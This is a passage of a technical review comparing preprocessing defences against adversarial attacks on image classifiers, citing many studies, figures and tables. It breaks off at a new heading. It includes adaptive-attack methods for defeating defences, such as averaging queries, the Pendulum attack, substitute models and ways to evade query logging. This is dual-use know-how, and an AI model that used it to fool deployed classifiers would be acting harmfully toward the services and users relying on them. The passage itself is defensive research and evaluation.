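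Other attackers print a pattern over a whole surface, which leaves no small region to mask. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that two such textures cut an undefended object detector's average precision (a score out of 100 for finding the right objects) to 0.23 and 5.94 in physical tests. The paper's defence splits the image by frequency instead of by location, and combines this with adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked images. Against patches designed to look natural, the combination kept average precision at 89.62 or above.

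The ranking of filters on patches depends most on whether the attacker expects them. Naseer and colleagues repeated the LaVAN test on 1,000 images with an attacker who used BPDA, running each filter normally but treating it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. The attack succeeded on 88% of the images without a filter, 83% with 3-bit colour, 75% with the median filter and 73.3% with JPEG. The median filter lost most of the benefit it had shown against the unaware attacker.

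Local gradients smoothing held the attack to 18% and digital watermarking to 25.6%. Those figures probably overstate how robust both defences are. The attacker computed gradients as if the defence did nothing, which is a fair approximation for JPEG but a poor one for a filter that sets pixels to zero, so the gradients were misleading. Going by the filter's formula, an attacker could also do better by keeping the patch smooth enough for its blocks to average below 0.1. Xiang, Bhagoji and their co-authors class both defences as heuristics that lack robustness against a strong adaptive attacker.

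Re-optimising a patch can undo most of the protection gained from adversarial training. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacked models that answer questions about infrared images, with a success rate of 94.33%. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 15.33%, but it rose to 78.00% when the attacker optimised a new patch against the retrained model. Repairing the image lowered the rate to 24.67%, but only when the defender told the repair program where the patch was. The paper doesn't report re-optimising the patch against image repair, so the 24.67% was measured against an attacker who didn't adapt.

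For perturbations spread over the whole image, Eleftheriadis and colleagues attacked models with the filter already in place. Under PGD on MNIST, accuracy was 79% with bit-depth reduction, 25% with the median filter and 0% with JPEG. On CIFAR-10, it was 0% with bit-depth reduction, 26% with the median filter and 1% with JPEG. Bit-depth reduction did better than the median filter on digits and worse on photographs, as in the BIM results of Xu and colleagues, but both filters did far worse on CIFAR-10 than they had in those results. The attacker's budget accounts for some of the difference, since PGD could change each value by 3% of the scale, while the earlier BIM images changed by 0.8%. Under HopSkipJump, a query attack that uses only the model's final label, none of the filters kept accuracy above 4% on MNIST or 8% on CIFAR-10, which is too low to rank them meaningfully.

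## Whether the type of transformation matters at equal strength

An alternative to the matching rule is that results depend mainly on how strongly a transformation alters the input, and hardly at all on its type. The comparison by Xu and colleagues can't settle this, because their filters differ in both strength and type. On CIFAR-10, the 2-by-2 median filter lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points and 5-bit colour lowers it by 0.3, so a gap between them under attack could come from strength or type.

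### Five transformations at equal distortion

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared five transformations by plotting accuracy on attacked images against distortion, the L2 distance between an input and its transformed version. Two of the transformations add noise, one Gaussian and one uniform, and a third reduces the number of colour levels. Frequency compression uses the Fourier transform to remove the image's finest detail. SVD compression writes the image as a sum of simple patterns computed from the image itself and keeps only the strongest.

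The attacks were PGD on CIFAR-10, with 40 steps from a random start, and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, with 100 iterations. Both were untargeted and tuned to find the smallest perturbation that worked, and the attacker did not know about the defence. The networks scored 93.56% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.13% on clean ImageNet images, and 0% on attacked ones. As the distortion increased, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, then fell. All five curves peaked at similar distortion and accuracy.

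Colour rounding resembles uniform noise because its errors are spread evenly over a small range if the pixel values are evenly spread. Rounding to 4 bits moves each value by at most 1/30 of the scale. Uniform noise between −B and B has an L2 length of about B√(n/3) over n values, or 6.7 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with B = 0.03. On one ImageNet photograph, Dziedzic and Krishnan measured an L2 distortion of 6.71 for that noise and 6.63 for 4-bit colour. Both restored the correct label, but so did SVD compression with a distortion of 1.82, so a defence doesn't always need a precise amount of distortion.

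They also give a mathematical reason for the similarity. If f is the model's confidence in a class and e is the change that the defence makes to x, then

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e·∇f(x) + ½ eᵀHe,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The two added terms can't exceed δ‖∇f(x)‖ + ½δ²λ, where δ is the length of e and λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. This limit depends on the length of e and not on its shape. However, e reaches the limit only if it points in the direction to which the model is most sensitive, so two changes of equal length can still have different effects. The more useful finding is that the largest eigenvalues were on average about ten times higher at adversarial images than at the originals. A disturbance can therefore overturn the model's answer on an attacked image and leave its answer on the original alone.

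### The recovery window

Dziedzic and Krishnan use the term "recovery window" for the range of distortions that restores the correct label. A transformation below this range is too weak to overwhelm the attacker's perturbation, and one above it destroys content needed for classification.

To show the window on a single ImageNet picture, they added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to an adversarial image and ran the model 100 times at each level. As the noise increased, the model's answers moved from the attacker's class to the correct class and then to unrelated ones. With larger perturbations, the window narrowed and finally closed, although they report that a person still couldn't see the perturbation. An attacker who doesn't minimise the perturbation can therefore defeat this kind of defence without knowing that it exists. They found a similar window in heart recordings, at distortions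 from 0.7 to 1.6.

A more recent experiment, in *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), shows both edges of the window clearly. It tested Floyd-Steinberg dithering, which rounds each pixel to the nearest of K levels per colour and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, so the average colour of an area stays about the same. The model was DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and the attack was PGD with a budget of 3/255, computed without the defence. The figures are percentages of photographs classified correctly.

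| Colour levels (K) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| no dithering | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 94.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 94.8 | 41.7 |
| 6 | 93.8 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 29.2 |

Most of the attack's effect remains with 20 levels, but with two the attack makes no difference because the model can't recognise the picture even without it.

### Why cruder attacks survive

The recovery window helps to explain an odd result in Xu and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10, the 2-by-2 median filter restored accuracy to 87% under the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner but only to 38% under FGSM, a much older and simpler attack. Even the 38% overstates the filter's effect, since 15 of the 100 FGSM images had never fooled the network. If those 15 were still classified correctly after filtering, the filter repaired only 23 of the other 85.

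FGSM perturbs each image by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would succeed, and its perturbations were on average three times as large in L2 norm as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The smaller perturbations leave the defender a wider range of workable transformation strengths. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) also argues that the Carlini-Wagner attack is considered effective partly because it changes images so little, and that a simple filter can undo it for the same reason. That paper tested a median filter on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a weaker network. Accuracy with the filter was 73.0% on clean images and 67.2% under the targeted L2 attack, a drop of only about six points.

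Printing an image and photographing it has a similar effect, though it was not designed as a defence. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* tested this on about 100 images per setting, all of which the network had confidently misclassified in digital form. With a budget of 16/255, printing and photographing restored the correct label for 5.1% of FGSM images, 60.0% of BIM images, and 87.5% of images from an iterative attack that aimed for the least likely class. According to the paper, the results differ because iterative methods rely on subtler changes. At smaller budgets of 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255, the share of FGSM images restored rose to 14.6%, 32.4% and 49.5%.

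Perturbation length doesn't fully explain how well a defence works. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Xu and colleagues, BIM's perturbations were shorter than those of the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner, yet the median filter restored only 56% under BIM, compared with 84% under Carlini-Wagner. This is probably because BIM keeps lowering the correct class's score after the label has flipped, while Carlini-Wagner stops as soon as the target class leads by a chosen margin. The defender has to undo the distance past the decision boundary, and the perturbation's length is only a rough guide to that distance.

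### Perturbations that carry over between defences

If transformations work in much the same way, an attacker may not need to know which one the operator chose. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this by running Carlini-Wagner against a network with one defence in place, then trying the resulting images on the same network with each of the other defences. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and added a sixth defence, Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, with the defence the attacker assumed in the rows and the one actually in place in the columns.

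| Attacker assumed | Frequency | Colour | SVD | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Frequency | 0.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Colour | 3.9 | 0.7 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| SVD | 2.0 | 48.0 | 0.8 | 46.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Gaussian | 4.5 | 48.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
| Uniform | 3.5 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 30.2 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
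| Laplace | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 46.7 |

An attacker who prepared for Laplace noise did well against every defence, cutting accuracy to about 24% under colour reduction, SVD compression and Gaussian noise. Preparing for frequency compression was nearly useless against the other five defences. Dziedzic and Krishnan advise an attacker to assume a strong defence, and the results in the table support this advice.

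This result is weaker evidence that the defences work alike. The six defences did not distort images equally in this test, and the table doesn't give the length of the perturbations in each row. Images built against Laplace noise may succeed against every defence simply because they lie further from the originals, which closes the recovery window for any defence.

The type of defence made more difference on 3,000 ImageNet images than on CIFAR-10. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adversarial images built against Laplace noise were again the most effective overall, leaving 18.6% accuracy under colour reduction and about 30% under Gaussian and uniform noise. But images built against SVD compression left accuracy above 72% under colour reduction and all three kinds of noise, close to the network's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, images built against SVD compression had cut accuracy under colour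 reduction to 48%.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) independently supports the idea that robustness to one transformation also makes images more robust to others. Its attack aimed only for robustness to Gaussian noise, but the resulting images also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary adversarial images.

### Where the type still matters

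The main comparison by Dziedzic and Krishnan used only perturbations spread over the whole image. For sparse perturbations, transformations of equal strength can give different results. On CIFAR-10, the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner produced perturbations more than twice as long as those of FGSM, yet the median filter restored 88% of the images because it can discard isolated outliers, which added noise would have to overwhelm. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) notes that images from JSMA, another sparse attack, tolerate added noise better because they contain a few very large changes.

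Stronger colour rounding might match the median filter, and a detection test by Xu and colleagues partly addresses this. They flagged an image if preprocessing changed the model's class probabilities by more than a threshold, set so that no more than 5% of clean images in the tuning half exceeded it. Against the L0 attack with the next class as target, the median filter flagged 98% of images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best of five colour depths, 3 bits in both cases, flagged 37% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on ImageNet. Extra strength therefore made up much of the difference on the larger ImageNet photographs, at least in changing the model's output, which is easier than restoring the correct answer.

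Dziedzic and Krishnan also describe attacks for which the type of transformation matters. One gradually lowers the contrast by moving every pixel towards mid-grey. Because the change is smooth, removing fine detail doesn't help, but reducing the colour levels does, up to a point. Small rotations and shifts defeat both transformations.

The two views are therefore compatible. Strength matters most when the perturbation is faint and spread over the whole image, and every candidate defence affects it roughly as noise would. The type of transformation matters when the perturbation has a structure, such as isolated pixels or a smooth shift, that one transformation can remove and another can't.

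Even for spread-out perturbations, L2 distance can be a poor measure of strength. A mirror image is usually very far from the original in L2 terms, but in tests by Belousov and colleagues, flipping the photographs lowered DINOv2's clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and restored just 31% under PGD. They also compared dithering with plain rounding at three colour levels. Plain rounding moves each value to its nearest level, which gives the closest image to the original that those levels allow. Dithering moves the image further, but it scored higher on both clean images (91.7% against 85.9%) and attacked ones (87.8% against 80.1%). At two levels, plain rounding scored higher on clean images (61.9% against 27.5%).

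#### JPEG and JPEG2000

Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) come close to testing whether type matters at equal strength in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*. JPEG compresses an image in separate blocks, whose edges show at low quality, while JPEG2000 uses wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes and positions. They matched the two formats by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared error, so equal PSNR means equal L2 distortion. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images at 23, 25, 28 and 31 decibels, where a lower number means more distortion. The table gives each format's best accuracy, the PSNR that produced it, and the accuracy at maximum compression.

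| Compression | FGSM, 5/255 | FGSM, 10/255 | FGSM, 20/255 | BIM, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.1 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 1.6 |
| JPEG, best PSNR | 50.2 (28) | 45.7 (25) | 36.1 (23) | 45.2 (25) |
| JPEG2000, best PSNR | 57.7 (25) | 47.3 (23) | 33.9 (23) | 46.1 (23) |
| JPEG, maximum | 47.5 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 22.9 |
| JPEG2000, maximum | 63.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 | 51.1 |

In three of the four columns, the best settings of the two formats are within about two points of each other, as the rival view predicts. JPEG2000 leads by 7.5 points against the weakest attack, a gap that chance would not easily explain with 1,000 images. It also leads by 5 to 28 points at maximum compression, but its files were then about half the size of the JPEG files, so that comparison isn't at equal strength. The recovery window appears again in the FGSM columns. As the attacker's budget grows, the best setting becomes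 coarser or stays at the coarsest PSNR tested, and it restores fewer images.

#### Compression designed for the model

*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) redesigns JPEG for a neural network instead of the human eye. Ordinary JPEG rounds fine patterns most coarsely, but the FGSM perturbations that Liu and colleagues measured were spread almost evenly over all 64 patterns in a block. Their version uses a rounding step of 30 for most patterns and 20 for the 15 that vary most in clean images, which they expect the network to rely on most.

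They derived the step size from the attacker's budget. If no pixel in a block changes by more than ε, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε. A coefficient that already sits on a rounding level returns to it if the change is less than half a step, so a step larger than 16ε removes the perturbation. For a budget of two colour levels, the step must be above 32. Sparse attacks call for a much larger step. A single pixel changed by 229 levels, which is typical of the L0 attack on ImageNet, can move a coefficient by about 55, so the step must be above 110.

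On 100 ImageNet photographs, with an attacker unaware of the defence, the redesigned compression restored an average of 56% over six attacks. Ordinary JPEG at quality 90 and 5-bit colour each restored about 21%. All three reduced clean accuracy by one point or less. A second version of the redesigned compression averaged 91%, but the operator must compress the image before the attacker alters it, so that the coefficients start on rounding levels. This might be possible with a camera the operator controls, but not with an image uploaded by a stranger.

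The 56% is consistent with the results of Dziedzic and Krishnan, because Liu and colleagues matched the defences by clean accuracy rather than distortion. Rounding with step q produces a typical error of up to q/√12, which is about 2.4 colour levels for 5-bit colour and up to about 8 for the redesigned compression. The redesigned compression could therefore distort the image perhaps three times as much as 5-bit colour for a similar loss of clean accuracy. This is an advantage for an operator, who cares more about lost accuracy than distance in pixel space.

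Simple transformations matched by clean accuracy don't always differ measurably in robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent that reads web pages as images, using strong perturbations built to survive web processing. JPEG at quality 60, 3-bit colour and light Gaussian noise each lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points. Under attack, JPEG and 3-bit colour each kept 40.0% of its choices correct, and Gaussian noise kept 33.8%. With only 60 pages, those figures are too close to rank, although a diffusion purifier with the same loss of clean accuracy kept 85.0% correct.

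## Small random noise against query attacks

In most of the experiments so far, the defence tried to undo a finished perturbation. A query attacker has to build the perturbation by querying the defended model, so noise can also disrupt the search by changing the model's answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found that very little noise may be enough to do this. They added fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 of the 255 colour levels, to every image the model received. They accept that such weak noise doesn't stop an attacker who has the model's weights.

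### How weak noise disturbs a search

The linear model from the first section shows why the two attackers fare differently. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who knows the weights shifts the output about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size does. A query attacker doesn't know the harmful direction and has to search for it with random steps, each of which typically shifts the output no further than noise of the same size does. Weak noise can therefore hide the effects of these steps, even though it can't undo the finished perturbation.

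Some score-based attacks estimate the slope of the loss by comparing the model's answers at x and x + hu, where u is a random direction. If noise gives each answer an independent error with standard deviation s, the difference between two answers has an error of √2·s, and dividing by h magnifies it. Byun and colleagues measured s by running 1,000 CIFAR-10 images through a network 100 times each. Their loss was the probability of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, and input noise of 0.01 made it vary by 0.04 on average. For a step of 0.01, the error in the estimated slope is

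√2 · s / h = √2 × 0.04 / 0.01 ≈ 5.7

Suppose the step really changes the loss by 0.001, so the true slope is 0.1. The error is then 57 times as large as the slope. Averaging T repeats of both queries divides the error by √T, so the attacker needs about 3,200 repeats, or 6,400 queries, to make the error as small as the slope in a single direction. The two-sided estimate described earlier, which compares x + hu with x − hu, halves the error but still leaves it far larger than the slope. In practice the attacker can tolerate large errors in each direction, because errors also partly cancel when the attack combines many directions.

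Other score-based attacks skip the slope. They make a random change and keep it if the loss falls. The Square attack, one of the strongest, changes square regions at random positions. Noise makes such an attack keep bad changes and reject good ones. In the linear model, with Gaussian steps of size h and noise of size σ, the noise reverses the apparent effect of a step with probability

arctan(√2 · σ / h) / π

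This is 4.5% when the noise is a tenth of the step, 30% when they are equal, and 48% when the noise is ten times the step. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) derive an expression of the same form for neural networks in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*.

A decision-based attacker sees only the label. Weak noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary image, but these attacks mostly query points close to the decision boundary, where noise changes the label more often. HopSkipJump, for example, finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, then uses the labels of nearby points to decide which way to move. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Byun and colleagues, noise of 0.01 changed the label on 2.1% of clean images but on about 25% of the queries from four decision-based attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*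 (2017), which introduced the Boundary Attack, describes these attacks as more robust to simple defences than gradient-based or score-based ones, but the results below suggest the opposite for random noise.

### How much protection the noise gives

Byun and colleagues attacked 250 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with an L2 budget of 5.0 and up to 20,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

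| Attack | Attacker sees | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | label | 88.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| HopSkipJump | label | 99.6 | 32.4 | 8.4 |
| GeoDA | label | 72.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| SimBA | scores | 74.4 | 50.4 | 10.0 |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 95.2 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Bandit | scores | 98.4 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| mean | | 87.9 | 29.5 | 10.0 |

Noise of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 76.13% to 75.47%. Noise of only 0.001, a quarter of one colour level, nearly stopped three of the six attacks. Random resizing and padding, which also changes on every query, held the mean attack success rate to 22.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, more than noise of 0.01 did.

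Later tests with other attacks and a larger budget were much less favourable to the defence. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. With noise of 0.01, the Square attack still succeeded on 85.9% of the images and NES, which estimates slopes, on 97.0%. Bandit's success rate fell from 99.6% to 53.2%. The larger budget explains part of the difference from the earlier results, because it leaves room for larger steps. Moving every value by 0.05 gives an L2 length of 19.4, almost four times what Byun and colleagues allowed.

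Step size is central to the theory in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021). The paper gives an upper bound on the number of queries that a slope-estimating attack needs to converge. The bound grows with (σ/h + 0.71)², where σ is the size of the noise and h is the size of the attack's steps. It is about six times its noise-free value when the noise equals the step, and about 230 times when the noise is ten times the step. Because it is an upper bound, it shows how many queries are enough but doesn't prove that fewer would fail. In the experiments, attacks failed more often as σ/h rose, as the theory predicts.

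An attacker can therefore counter the noise by taking larger steps. When Qin and colleagues set both the noise and NES's step to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the attack almost never failed. They criticise earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, for overlooking this. But the slope over a long step is a poor estimate of the slope at the starting point, so larger steps can also make attacks fail more often. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%.

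Qin and colleagues then let the attacker tune both the step and the number of repeats. With noise of 0.02, the Square attack failed on only 10.1% of ImageNet images and 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 and 3.0 points respectively. Fine-tuning the model on noisy images first let them raise the noise to 0.05. Square then failed on 37.8% of CIFAR-10 images but only 14.6% of ImageNet images. Adding noise of 0.05 to an adversarially trained model raised the failure rates to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on ImageNet, but clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 58.2%, against 74.9% for the ordinary model.

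### Repeated queries and substitute models

An attacker can counter random noise by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. This is the query version of EOT, which averages gradients. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, taking the most common label among T repeats.

| Total queries | No repeats | With repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7 | 18.2 (T = 5) |
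| 50,000 | 29.0 | 29.3 (T = 5) |
| 100,000 | 30.1 | 34.9 (T = 10) |
| 200,000 | 31.0 | 46.6 (T = 20) |

The figures are success rates in per cent. Without noise, the attack reached 89.2% in 10,000 queries. Byun and colleagues conclude that a limited query budget makes the averaging attack less effective. That fits the top row, where repeats use up queries the attack needs for new steps. With 200,000 queries, though, repeating each query 20 times raises the success rate by more than 15 percentage points compared with not repeating them.

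Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can't recover the noiseless output, because a neural network is not linear. In their example, the function F(x) = xᵀx is 0 at the origin, but adding noise of 0.01 to each of 150,528 inputs raises its average there to about 15. This objection matters little for an attacker who compares averages. The noise in this example adds the same 15 at every point, so subtracting one average from another removes it. The attacker also has to fool the noisy system, and can measure that system's average behaviour by repeating queries.

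Repeating queries helps an attacker most when the defence relies on spoiling single comparisons. Qin and colleagues found that averaging ten repeats cut the Square attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%, with 10,000 queries in total and noise of 0.02. For NES, the failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. NES already averages over many directions, so it probably gains more from trying a new direction than from measuring an old one again. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger effect on a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging ten repeats lowered its robust accuracy under Square from 27.1% to 3.2%, also with 10,000 queries in total.

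Dashtbani and colleagues report that averaging ten repeats of each query raised the Square attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% to 82.7% with noise of 0.01, but the averaging attacker also had ten times as many queries. In their main test, Square succeeded on 89.8% of images with up to 10,000 queries and no repeats. The extra queries alone may therefore account for this entire gain.

Noise protects much less when the attacker has a source of search directions other than queries. The Subspace attack takes gradients from substitute models and uses queries only to refine them. Byun and colleagues gave it two substitutes trained on a small separate dataset. With noise of 0.01, it succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet images, all within the first 5,000 queries, compared with the mean of 10.0% for unguided attacks. Against an adversarially trained model, the attack's success rate was 81.6% without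 noise and 42.4% with noise. Most of that 42.4% consists of images the model misclassified before any attack, and excluding them the rate was 16.4%.

An attacker without a suitable substitute model can train one on the target model's outputs. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences against attackers who train substitutes, some of them on labels from the defended model. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. Weak input noise was not among the nine, but it changes only about 2% of labels on clean images, so it would leave the attacker's training data almost intact.

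### Noise inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to the values passed between a network's layers instead of to the image. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't strictly preprocessing. In their theory, noise at a layer misleads the attacker more when the loss is more sensitive to that layer's values relative to the input. They found that this relative sensitivity rises as the attacker moves an image towards the decision boundary, so the noise is most disruptive when the attack is close to succeeding.

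The comparison of hidden noise with input noise used up to 10,000 queries of the Square attack, at similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy at about 94.9%, VGG19 kept 58.4% robust accuracy with hidden noise and 27.1% with input noise. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 showed no consistent difference between the two. Averaging over ten repeats weakens hidden noise too, reducing the 58.4% to 23.1%.

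On ImageNet, the choice of model mattered more than whether the noise was added to the input or the hidden layers. Input noise that lowered each model's clean accuracy by 1.9 points left DeiT, a vision transformer, with 67.2% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 with 39.8%. Input noise did better than hidden noise against SignFlip, a decision-based attack. On CIFAR-10, it left VGG19 with 86.0% robust accuracy, compared with 76.5% for hidden noise and 6.4% for no defence.

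### Altering the scores

An operator worried only about score-based attacks can alter the scores instead of the image. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the model's logits, its raw class scores, by a new positive random factor for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order, so clean accuracy doesn't change. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the Square attack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 85.9% for input noise of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten repeats raised the attack's success rate only from 36.3% to 42.5%.

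There are better attacks on this defence than averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the scaled logits. Scaling multiplies every gap between logits by the same random factor, so dividing one gap by another cancels it. An attacker could use the gap between the top two classes, divided by the gap between the first and third, as the loss. The 42.5% therefore probably understates what an attacker who knows the defence could achieve.

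Some defences alter the scores by a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reshapes them so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave, which traps a search in the wave's low points. Dashtbani and colleagues counter it with an attack called Pendulum, which starts trying to raise the loss after k failed attempts to lower it, and reverses again after k failures in that direction. With k = 10, Pendulum increased Square's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

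*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to keep the attacker's direction wrong throughout the search. It computes the true gradient of the attacker's loss, then changes the returned probabilities so that an attacker who follows them moves away from that gradient. It keeps the top class unchanged and limits how far the probabilities can move. Averaging repeated queries doesn't remove the error because the error is the same each time. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with input noise and 30.7% with gradient confusion.

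On ImageNet with a vision transformer, Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, averaging and Pendulum, against three defences. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of images under gradient confusion, 36.2% under random logit scaling and 40.5% under AAA. But the ordinary Square attack had reached 33.8% against gradient confusion on the same model, so neither adaptive attack seems to have exploited that defence. Averaging targets random defences and Pendulum targets AAA, so the test doesn't show how well an attack built for gradient confusion would do. Gradient confusion also makes inference about 15% slower and distorts the probabilities about five times as much as input noise does, which matters to users who rely on them.

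None of these methods helps against an attacker who uses only labels, because they never or almost never change the top class. In the SignFlip test on VGG19 by Nguyen and colleagues, robust accuracy was 6.4% without any defence, 5.7% with AAA and 86.0% with input noise. Input noise is therefore the better choice for a service that returns only labels.

### Fixed preprocessing and random purifiers

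Ordinary image services already crop, resize or compress the images users send them. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single such step can make decision-based attacks up to seven times less effective if the attacker doesn't account for it. They attribute this to invariance, meaning that many different inputs look the same after preprocessing, so the attacker wastes effort on changes that never reach the model.

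For example, suppose a service shrinks an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each neighbourhood. It keeps about 4.8% of the pixels. If the attacker perturbs all pixels equally, the whole perturbation has an L2 length 4.6 times that of the part the model receives. An attacker who knows the resizing rule can avoid this waste by changing only the pixels the service keeps.

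This protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that account for known preprocessors and outperform attacks that don't, along with an extraction attack that identifies which preprocessors a service uses. A fixed step can be identified this way because it treats every query alike. To test a guess, an attacker could submit two images that the suspected step would make identical and see whether the answers ever differ. Fresh noise prevents this kind of inference, since knowing its distribution doesn't reveal the next draw. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* similarly finds that most defences meant to make resizing safe fail against a decision-based attack that accounts for the resizing.

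Fixed preprocessing can even speed up an attack. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual bound on the number of queries shrinks if a fixed transformation brings inputs closer together, as smoothing does. The figures from its CIFAR-10 experiment are the percentages of images classified correctly after 200 or 2,500 queries of the Square attack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

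| Defence | Clean | 200 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.8 | 26.6 | 0.9 |
| spatial smoothing | 76.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DISCO (a fixed learned purifier) | 86.3 | 21.0 | 2.1 |
| random noise | 77.1 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| PuriDefense | 84.1 | 77.3 | 67.8 |
| adversarial training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 67.3 |

Smoothing did worse than no defence, even after allowing for the 18 points of clean accuracy it loses. After 200 queries, the model with smoothing retained 7% of its clean accuracy, while the undefended model retained 28% of its own. DISCO, a neural network trained to restore attacked images, did barely better than the undefended model once the attacker had 2,500 queries.

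PuriDefense makes purification random. It trains several small networks to restore attacked images, divides each incoming image into patches and assigns a randomly chosen network to each patch. Each patch passes through only one network, so the amount of computation stays about the same however many networks are in the pool. Against the Square attack, PuriDefense matched adversarial training without changing the classifier, and it beat random noise on both clean and robust accuracy. It still lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points. The noise in this comparison lowered it by 17.7 points, far more than the noise of 0.01 or 0.02 in the other studies, so the table doesn't show how PuriDefense compares with weak noise at a similar loss of clean accuracy.

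### Logging similar queries

A query attacker sends many variants of the same image, and the operator can also look for this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of queries and checking whether a sequence looks like an attempt to construct an adversarial example. It also introduces query blinding, a class of attacks that disguise the sequence to evade such checks. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long intervals between queries, which forces the operator to store and search a long history.

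Logging and noise should complement each other. Noise makes the attacker send more queries, and averaging out the noise means sending the same image repeatedly, which is the easiest pattern to detect. Some services can also penalise suspicious content directly. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* argues that counting all queries equally misjudges how hard it is to attack systems that filter harmful material, because a query that the filter flags can lead to throttling or a suspended account. Existing decision-based attacks send many such queries, so an attacker may lose access long before using up the 20,000 or 200,000 queries that researchers allow.

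## Transfer attacks and perturbations built to survive processing

A transfer attacker builds the adversarial image on a surrogate model and sends the victim model only the finished image. Adding noise to the victim model's inputs therefore can't disrupt the attacker's search, and the operator won't find a run of similar queries in the logs. Preprocessing can still help because the attacker tuned the perturbation on a different model and, unless they planned for processing, on unprocessed images.

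### Why tuned perturbations break

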